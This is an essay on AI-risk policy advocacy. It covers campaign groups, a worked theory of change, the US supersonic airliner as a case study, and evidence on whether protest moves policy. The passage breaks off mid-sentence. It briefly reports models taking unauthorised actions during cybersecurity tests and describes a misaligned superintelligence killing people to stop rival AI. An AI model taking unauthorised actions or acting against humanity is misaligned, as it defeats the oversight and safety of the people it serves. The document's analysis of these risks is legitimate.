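# How policy advocacy might reduce existential risk from AI, and when it changes the course of development

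## Who campaigns on AI risk, and what they hope policy will do

Policy advocacy on AI risk is organised effort to change what governments and companies do about advanced artificial intelligence, in the hope of preventing a catastrophe or making one less likely. It ranges from street protest and advertising to private briefings for legislators and election spending. All of it rests on a theory of change, which is a stated or assumed causal chain from what campaigners do to the outcome they want. Here that outcome is a lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some campaigners seek a pause, a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI by one company, one country or all of them. Others would let companies keep building under binding safety rules. A lobby with money from AI investors and executives opposes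 both groups. It wants light rules, written by Washington rather than the states.

### The case for worry

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at every intellectual task. Engineers would train such a system on huge quantities of data and reward it for results rather than write its aims directly, and nobody has a dependable way to check what aims training has produced. Researchers call giving AI the aims its makers intend the alignment problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on this problem for about two decades and now expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI staff, describes two ways extinction might follow if a system had the wrong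 aims and could outwit its makers. The AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or people might die as a side effect of its pursuit of something else.

Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. The law professor John Bliss explains in *Existential Advocacy*, his study of the movement's lawyers, that this method fails here because nobody gets a second attempt after an extinction.

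Critics doubt every step, especially the idea that a single machine will leap far ahead of everyone. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) granted that many people find these assumptions too strong, but he did not think the danger depended on them. Better sensors and faster analysis of satellite images could undermine nuclear deterrence, and cheap surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent. In such cases there may be no reckless engineer to restrain, because the harm comes from many actors responding to one another.

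Estimates of the danger differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century, while William MacAskill, another philosopher, thinks the total risk from all causes is probably below one percent. Bliss reports both estimates, along with a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. He describes this as the chance of extinction, but extinction was only one example of such an outcome. There are no past cases against which to test these numbers. The argument for acting depends on how much is at stake. Someone who accepts even the 5% figure has reason to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk.

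### Why no company wants to stop alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Investors and customers who want the best model on the market fund this training.

If one of these companies decides that its next model is too dangerous to train and stops alone, it loses customers, staff and investment, and a rival builds the model anyway, perhaps with less care. If all of them stop, none loses its place and the danger falls. So a company can sincerely want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Dafoe similarly argued that developers who think the winner will take everything have a strong incentive to "cut corners". The campaign group PauseAI applies the same reasoning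 to governments. Its *Theory of Change* concedes that politicians who fully understood the risk might still not want to slow their own country down.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit this account. Fortune (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, and that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. But OpenAI told journalists that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. According to another Fortune (2026) report, Coxon complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

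### From quiet influence to mass politics

For most of the field's history, people concerned about AI risk did not campaign. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under a different name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that aligning it would be a serious problem, and the institute turned to research. At Oxford, a community of academics began to study existential risk more broadly. Their successors have entered law and politics only in the past few years, and Bliss found that legislators did not always welcome them. One advocate recalled that legislators usually answered that there were "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", meaning that they had more immediate problems.

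Dafoe explained the reasoning behind the quieter approach. He argued that particular people, perhaps chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state, will at some point make decisions that matter, and that research done beforehand can help them. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay in the trained people, reputations and connections that a research field creates, rather than in written answers. He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail".

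Dafoe's model was the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly when he presented it to the world. Dafoe concluded that the field should prepare experts with trusted access to the people "in the room". He later took a role of this kind himself. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him in an interview as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance.

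This theory of change depends little on mass opinion, and it needs time. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, objects that advocacy would probably come too late if it had to wait for ten or twenty years of reports and then a consensus. He also found more effort going into research than advocacy, citing an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

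Campaigners turned to the public in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, an unofficial compilation, reports that the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and that the companies ignored it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, presumably because, unlike the letter, it did not ask them to do anything.

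The statement gave later campaigners credibility, but its reach was limited. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who lead ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators, say that most of the legislators they met in more than 300 meetings had never heard of it. ControlAI has some interest in finding legislators uninformed, because it asks donors to fund its briefings.

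By September 2026, AI risk had reached electoral politics. On September 3, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Coxon's resignation followed within a week and drew enormous attention, although the warning was old, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promoted the ban together. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

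### One chain, from campaign to lower risk

A British bill of the same month shows what a complete theory of change has to contain.

1. Campaigners act. ControlAI briefs legislators, works with journalists and helps members of the public write to their representatives.
2. Attention grows. More than 125 UK lawmakers support the campaign, by the count in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, and the group takes credit for prompting two debates in the House of Lords.
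3. A bill appears. With a parliamentary lawyer's help the group wrote ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors and start the government towards international negotiations. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sponsored it.
4. Parliament passes the bill. Bills of this kind, without government backing, usually have little chance and often serve to raise awareness, notes MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).
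5. Officials enforce the law. They have to recognise a forbidden precursor when they see one, which means seeing inside data centres, and they need penalties that companies fear.
6. Developers change what they do. They abandon the work, and do not merely rename it or move it abroad.
7. The risk falls. This requires that nobody elsewhere builds the same thing. ControlAI accepts as much, and describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

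In September 2026 this chain had reached its third link. Six steps lead from the first link to the last, and if each independently had an even chance of success, the chance of completing all six would be 1 in 64. That calculation understates the chance of success because the steps are not independent. A public angry enough to force a law through Parliament, for example, would probably insist on its enforcement too. In a document that asks for money, Miotti and colleagues guess that their own campaign has about a 10% chance of winning an international prohibition with a budget of $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with around $500 million.

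According to Dickens, policy can reduce AI risk by legally enforcing safety measures or by slowing development. Slowing down helps with alignment only if somebody uses the extra time to make progress on it.

### The campaigners and their aims

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants to halt frontier development everywhere "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Its 2024 proposal applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, a level the industry passed long ago. PauseAI (2024) urged individual countries to act at once, but did not expect any of them to hold back for long while others continued, so it proposed two routes to a global halt. One is a treaty, which it hopes protests and amateur lobbying will persuade politicians to want. The other is to halt development through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used in training, TSMC manufactures them,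 and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a stoppage at any of these companies would stop everyone.

MIRI shares the goal and addresses governments more directly. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote its model treaty, which would limit the scale of AI training and forbid some kinds of research. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that the political will does not yet exist.

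ControlAI also wants a prohibition. Its staff meet legislators, ask each for public support and count how many give it. In Canada, a single employee with no previous experience in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The group talks about extinction and no other harm from AI, because it expects vaguer worries to produce weak laws. Miotti and colleagues think governments have failed to act mainly out of ignorance, since almost nobody, once informed, would gamble on extinction. PauseAI gives more weight to interests, which a briefing doesn't change. A legislator's signature can't settle which view is right because signing carries so little political risk, so a vote that carried more would be better evidence.

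The Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, have backed binding safety law. In 2024 Encode and the center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. This approach requires less of politicians than a halt to development would, but it works only if the rules make models safer while their developers continue to compete.

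Public First Action funds candidates through several political action committees. Its head, Brad Carson, said of powerful models that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". Anthropic gave the group $20 million, to be spent only on educating the public, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The group's chief opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the launch statement, reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), its leaders promised to "make sure innovation wins". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they want to elect candidates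 from both parties who favour one federal policy over a state-by-state approach.

The division between the two networks is less clear than that suggests. They differ most over preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, but Carson would accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI companies. According to CNBC, it began supporting the act after the governor had secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties. It still spent money to defeat Alex Bores, a legislator who had pushed for the tougher version.

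Campaigners on all sides try to influence frontier AI developers through public opinion and protest, private persuasion of officials, elections, and crises that give prepared proposals a chance of being adopted. They also pursue laws and lawsuits, standards and company pledges, limits on chips and data centres, and agreements between rival states.

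## What counts as changing a trajectory, and how to assign the credit

The British bill would lower the risk only if developers then acted differently. A campaign can change one part of what they do and leave the rest alone. A development trajectory, the path a technology takes, includes its pace (how soon each new capability arrives), its direction (which capabilities engineers pursue and which they neglect), and its safeguards, such as tests before release or limits on where people may use the technology. It also includes who builds the technology, in which country, and under which government.

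PauseAI and MIRI mainly want to change the pace of AI development, while SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was about safeguards. A campaign can also improve one aspect of development and worsen another. If one country halted frontier training and its engineers moved abroad, development might slow for a year or two and then continue under a government that the campaigners could not lobby.

A policy output is a written decision, such as a law, an order, a standard or a treaty. Its effect is what people then do differently. Campaigners tend to count outputs, which have dates and signatures. But an output may have no effect, either because nobody enforces it or because it requires only what companies were already doing.

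### The American supersonic airliner

The US supersonic airliner is a good case for working out what a campaign changed. Congress cancelled the plane in 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion on it and campaigners had fought it for four years. But it was also a poor investment, and its European rival, Concorde, flew anyway.

President Kennedy launched the supersonic transport project in June 1963, just after Pan Am took options on Concorde. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe it in *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to less than 1.5 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure while the plane cruised and less than 2 while it accelerated. Boeing, which won the contract, could not meet those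 limits with a profitable plane. By 1969 the design weighed more than twice the original target, and the expected booms had grown to 2 and 3.5 pounds. The government abandoned the limits. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an official had told the *New York Times* in 1966. Kennedy's limits were a policy output, but they did not make the aircraft quieter.

Organised opposition began in March 1967, when William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator at Harvard, and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran the League in his spare time and addressed newsletters to about 4,000 members with a machine he built in his attic. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" beneath likely routes, and his handbook against the plane sold more than 100,000 copies.

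For more than two years this had little effect on Congress, and neither did the government's own reviewers, who were as damning as Shurcliff. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in early 1969. A panel in one found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the boom intolerable. The other, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the project and kept Garwin's report secret. A congressman forced the release of the first review's papers, but Congress still voted the money that year by its usual wide margin.

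Congressional support for the supersonic transport then weakened. In May 1970 the House approved its funding by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) describes how the House revived the project in a surprise vote that May. The Senate ended it a week later, by 58 to 39 according to HistoryNet.

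Meanwhile, environmental groups had made the plane an issue in the 1970 elections. Laurence Moss, a young engineer, assembled a coalition of opponents that helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against it. The Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the contract money their states could expect. The economist George Eads drew a rival map, on which nearly every state paid more in taxes than it got back. Garwin testified that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at the airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together.

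Historians disagree about how much the opposition mattered. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits it with a victory "against all odds" and calls the sonic boom the key to that victory. HistoryNet points out that the Senate debate was mostly about whether the plane made economic sense. Bugos names five causes: public opposition, muddled leadership, wavering government commitment, a badly chosen formula for sharing costs with industry, and too little early research. The estimated price per plane had risen from $10–15 million in 1963 to $60–80 million.

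The economic explanation doesn't fit the timing well. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's own proposal used, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme, but Congress funded it for years anyway. By 1970, senators had to defend it to voters. The debate about economics is also little reason to deny the campaigners credit, because they had recruited many of the economists.

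But the campaign doesn't explain why the plane was never revived. The plane's supporters tried in 1971 to continue the project with private money, but Bugos reports that they could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or financiers.

If nobody had campaigned, Congress would probably have paid for the two prototypes, and the airlines would have had to decide whether to buy the plane. In 1973 Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on Concorde because they did not believe they could sell enough tickets to cover its costs. By Moss's figures, the American plane would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. The evidence doesn't prove it, but I think the campaign most likely ended a doomed project a few years early. American Heritage suggests, however, that the plane's defenders might have won if the project had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs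 at stake.

The cancellation stopped one builder but left others free to continue. The Press (1971), a New Zealand newspaper, expected the American vote to encourage opponents of Concorde in England and France, and Shurcliff's league paid for about a third of the British campaign. Both governments continued with Concorde, but only their state-owned airlines bought the plane.

The campaign's most durable result was the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States without special authorisation. Primack and von Hippel credit Shurcliff with the ban more than anyone else. Nixon's government had promised in 1969 that the airliner would not fly supersonically over the country, but that promise committed it to little. The next year Nixon told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would cross the country in an hour and a half, which would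 require supersonic flight. The ban limited Concorde's supersonic flights to the oceans and was still in force more than fifty years later, when the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing it with a noise limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. In a 1964 test over Oklahoma City, booms averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot drew more than 15,000 complaints.

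Congress could cancel the airliner by declining to fund it. But private investors fund frontier AI, so legislators would have to ban the work and enforce the ban, which demands much more of them.

### The argument that AI is inevitable

Some people think no campaign can do to AI what Shurcliff's did to the airliner. The best-known statement of this view comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from his book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit or, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage. He argues in the book that containment almost always fails and that "proliferation is the default". The version of his argument below also draws on other writers.

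1. General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions, have always spread across the world in the end.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. Countries and companies that refuse such a technology lose ground to those that adopt it.
4. So somebody will build advanced AI, whatever campaigners do.
5. So campaigners cannot change its trajectory.

The list of cases supporting the first premise is weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, notes that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet. But a technology has to spread widely to qualify as general-purpose, so the list could not include one that people had successfully refused.

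Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has studied protests against technology, objects to the second premise. Harrison argues that even if AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the printing press, they are poor guides to whether anyone can restrain it. Individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, while a handful of very rich companies build frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. A government can find a handful of companies more easily than thousands of tinkerers, but the companies can afford better lobbyists.

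Dafoe's reasoning for the third premise is that military and economic competition works as a selection pressure. Societies that adopt powerful technologies tend to outlast or dominate those that don't, whatever their members would have preferred. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rivalry. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological progress stops, humanity will eventually develop every important basic capability that is possible.

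The problem is in the last step, because Bostrom's conjecture doesn't include dates. It would be true whether people built superintelligence in 2030 or 2300, and with or without a reliable way to control it. Dafoe, too, accepts that groups have a good deal of room to steer a technology on shorter timescales. Suleyman's examples of failed containment include the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, and Japan, whose rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years. Delays that long would be valuable to anyone who wants more time to solve the alignment problem.

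Those delays are a poor model for AI, though. Both societies eventually had to adopt what they had refused, and a country that gave up AI today might suffer for it within years. Competition is therefore a serious objection to a country stopping alone, but a weaker one to rivals stopping together.

It also matters what a campaign asks for. If Bostrom and Dafoe are right, the permanent ban that Sanders proposes will probably fail eventually. A delay is easier to defend. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, concedes that nobody can prevent superintelligence forever and proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

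Suleyman has never held the fatalistic position consistently. *The Coming Wave* says that the option of slowing down "isn't there", but its containment programme includes buying time through choke points in the hardware supply. In the excerpt, Suleyman writes that "decisions technologists and societies make at the source can still shape outcomes". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft was joining the race to superintelligence but would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman has also promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. This promise makes sense only if a company can choose to stop, and it is unclear whether Microsoft would keep it while its rivals continued.

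### Finding out what a campaign caused

The counterfactual effect of a campaign is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to infer it.

One method is process tracing, in which the researcher works out what evidence each explanation would leave behind, then looks for it in votes, letters and the recollections of the people involved. If new information had turned Congress against the airliner, the votes should have shifted in 1969, when the unfavourable reviews came out, but they shifted in 1970, after the campaign had become national news. An aide to Senator Warren Magnuson, the plane's chief defender, later explained that trading votes and pressuring colleagues stop working once an issue has the whole country's attention. This is good evidence that the campaign mattered, since Magnuson's staff had no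 reason to exaggerate its influence. Evidence from campaigners deserves more suspicion. An officer of Shurcliff's league said that a long conversation with Garwin had done most to decide one senator's vote, and he may well have been right, but the league had an interest in saying so.

Tracing the process does not rule out every rival explanation. The economy was weak in 1970 and the federal budget was tight, which would have made an expensive airliner harder to defend in any case.

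A second method is to compare similar cases that differ in the strength of the campaign. Britain and France kept their airliner, and their voters were less agitated about it than Americans were. But Concorde was also further along, having flown by 1969 while Boeing was still redesigning its plane. A later American project makes a better comparison. Boeing abandoned the High Speed Civil Transport, another supersonic airliner with heavy government funding, because it could not make the price cover the cost. That suggests economics could have ended the earlier project too. Even here, the campaign's effect is hard to rule out, because the 1973 ban had closed the routes over land and so reduced what the later plane could earn.

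The third method is to estimate the probability of the outcome with the campaign and without it, and subtract. Harrison did this for protests against several technologies, counting public advocacy as protest. The figures below are ranges for the difference, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
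| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Later international treaties on nuclear arms | 5–15 |
| Britain changes its climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs at home, late 1970s | 5–25 |
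| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

Harrison thinks that protest made the European moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The estimates are lower for treaties than for the national decisions that came before them, as one would expect if protesters have less influence over each later step. The highest range is for British climate policy, where Harrison's evidence consists largely of targets and pledges, which are outputs and don't show how far emissions fell.

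These are Harrison's judgements alone, made after a few hours of research on most of the cases, though he studied GM crops for longer. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests, and he asked readers to correct his account of the history.

Readers found a problem with Harrison's first measure, which subtracted the chance of the outcome without protest from 100%. This treats the outcome as certain once people protest, just because it happened. Suppose a government had a 60% chance of banning something anyway, and protest raised the chance to 70%. Under the first formula, the protesters would get credit for 40 percentage points when they added 10. Harrison changed the measure to the difference between the probabilities with and without protest. However, another reader then took "5–15%" to mean a 5% chance with protest and a 15% chance without it.

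Even the corrected figure isn't a share of the credit. If protest raises the chance of a ban from 20% to 50% and never prevents one, it adds 30 percentage points, but two of every five bans that follow such protests would have happened anyway. When a ban does follow, there is therefore a 60% chance that the protest made the difference.

Another difficulty is that Harrison looked for cases where a technology was restrained and protest might have helped. Such a list can show that protest sometimes works, but not how often, because it leaves out the campaigns that achieved nothing.

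Hindsight distorts the count in the other direction, because once a campaign has stopped a technology, people tend to decide that the technology was never going to work and leave the campaign out of the history. Harrison left the airliner out of the main list partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. Perhaps they did, but 26 airlines still had 122 of the planes on order when the Senate stopped the project. A fairer sample would start from all the campaigns of some period, regardless of how they ended.

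### A worked example

The same arithmetic can look forward, to a campaign that has not yet succeeded or failed. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a campaign for an AI safety law raises the chance that the law passes by 5 percentage points. If it passes, there is a 0.5 chance that officials enforce it. If they enforce it, there is a 0.4 chance that developers change their conduct in a way that matters. If they do, existential risk falls by 5% of whatever it was before. The expected reduction is

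0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 0.05% of the risk. Someone who starts from a 5% chance of extinction would then expect the campaign to lower it by 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 200,000 lives.

Now suppose the campaign also has a 2% chance of making matters worse, perhaps by driving development somewhere less careful, and that this would cause a 3% relative increase in the risk. The expected increase is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 0.06%. That is larger than the expected benefit, so the campaign would be expected to do slightly more harm than good. If that chance were 1%, the campaign would be worthwhile again. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in a case like this, so this kind of calculation is more useful for finding the assumptions that matter than for deciding whether to campaign.

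The links may also be correlated, as they probably are for the British bill. Suppose the public is equally likely to care a great deal about AI or very little. If it cares, the chance of enforcement is 0.8 and the chance that conduct then changes is 0.7. If it doesn't, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.20. But the chance that both links hold is 0.56 if the public cares and 0.02 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.29. If the campaign adds its 5 points in both cases, the expected benefit rises to about 0.07%, which exceeds the 0.06% harm.

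A bill's chance of passing and its chance of changing what developers do can also be negatively correlated, because sponsors often weaken a bill to get it passed, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. A campaigner who estimates the two chances separately will then expect too much from the law.

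## Public opinion and protest

Most Americans already agree with campaigners that AI is developing too fast. In a September poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), 64% of adults said its development was "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Congress has not slowed AI development, though, and President Trump opposes slowing it because he fears giving China an advantage.

"Public support" covers three things. Agreement is which side someone takes. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Willingness to act is whether they would, for example, sign a petition, write to a legislator, join a march or change their vote over it. A politician can safely ignore a majority that agrees with the campaigners but cares more about something else.

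### Why a majority may not get its way

In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could call every goal important, so this figure may overstate the issue's salience. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar rating for protecting American workers, and most adults also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly.

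Questions that make people choose are a better test. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that when respondents named important problems without prompting, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey took place a year before the incidents of summer 2026, and AI probably ranks higher now. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, argues that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote.

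Salience matters to a politician because voters who hold an opinion on an issue may not change their vote over it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 64 of every 100 voters in a district think AI is moving too fast, but only 2 of them would change their vote over it. If the legislator backs a pause, AI companies will pay for advertisements, which need not mention AI, and the legislator will lose 4 votes as a result. Siding with the majority would then gain the legislator 2 votes and lose 4.

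Competition between the parties could change this calculation, but few Americans think either party would handle AI better, so neither has much reason to fear losing voters to the other. People who answer "too fast" might also want different remedies, such as a treaty, a tax on automation or an age limit for chatbots, and might dislike the bill that campaigners propose.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found a similar gap on other issues by comparing opinion on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government then did. Once they allowed for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference. However, affluent and average citizens usually wanted the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

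### Does protest move policy?

Protest is the traditional way to make politicians notice an opinion they have been ignoring. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) tested whether it changes policy. He counted protests by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995, as reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. He compared each year's count with the next year's change in policy, measured by environmental spending, nuclear power production, permits for new reactors and defence spending.

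Protest alone had no detectable benefit for any of the three movements. The only statistically significant result was a weak one, that defence spending tended to rise after years with more peace protests, the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Protest also did not seem to work indirectly, by first winning over the public or politicians who then changed the policy.

Giugni found an effect when protest, favourable public opinion and support from politicians coincided. For the ecology movement, this combination had a correlation of 0.66 with federal environmental spending, compared with 0.02 for protest alone.

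Each result rests on 20 or fewer yearly observations, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of protest. It could also have exaggerated the combined effect, because Giugni multiplied the three factors together without also including each separately. Some of the 0.66 may therefore reflect the politicians' support rather than protest.

Giugni also tried measures of salience in place of opinion, and these did not predict policy either. This is evidence against the view that advocates should mainly try to make people care more, although the supersonic airliner did lose its support in Congress once it had national attention. He also found that politicians made more sympathetic statements as the movements' organisations gained members, but policy did not follow.

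The peace movement achieved the least, as he had expected, because governments have less freedom in foreign policy and are less willing to give way when the state's core interests are at stake. Since Trump treats AI as a contest with China, a pause would face both obstacles.

By contrast, the sociologist Jon Agnone found that protest directly increased federal environmental legislation between 1960 and 1998, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The review comes from Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest. Both results could be right, because Agnone's period includes 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, while Giugni's begins after that wave of lawmaking. The two also measured different outcomes, as Giugni looked mostly at spending rather than laws.

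Neither study fully accounts for the fact that people tend to protest when opinion is already shifting, so a march and a later law may have the same cause. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. On April 15, 2009, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies in 542 American counties, and rain kept people away from some of them. Among places with a similar chance of rain in April, which ones got rain that day was close to random, so later differences between rainy and dry places were probably due to the rallies.

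Eighteen months later, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, against an average of 12%. In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was about 1 point higher in dry counties. Sitting members from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote that year, out of the 24 that a conservative group scored. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall from other April days between 1980 and 2008, no day gave an overall effect as large.

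They also estimated that each extra protester brought the Republicans about 12 extra votes. This estimate is less reliable, because it assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. Rain also reduced newspaper coverage of the rallies, which may have affected voters separately. Many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless of how the dry districts' members voted.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together local people who went on organising. Attendance at the following year's rallies was about twice as high in places where it had not rained on the first. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to take up its demands, so the result fits Giugni's finding that protest needs allies.

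### The protests against AI companies

Protests against AI have been much smaller. In a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, a member of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized". That September two activists went on hunger strike, one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and the other outside Google DeepMind's in London.

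In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and a PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. By comparison, the average Tea Party rally drew 815 people, and hundreds of those rallies were held on a single day.

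PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Many marchers came because of data centres' water use, or because AI companies had copied their art. An alliance like this can grow faster than one that requires every member to worry about extinction, but its members may disagree about what would count as success.

Turnout doesn't show whether a protest changed the minds of people who stayed at home. The closest measured evidence comes from climate protest. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that randomly assigned some people to read an article about disruptive protests. Readers became more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems, and slightly more likely to support environmental policies. But fewer of them called themselves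 environmentalists, and the article did not measurably change what they intended to do.

Disruptive protest may also help other groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical or a moderate agenda, and whether it used peaceful marches or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocating violence against farmers.

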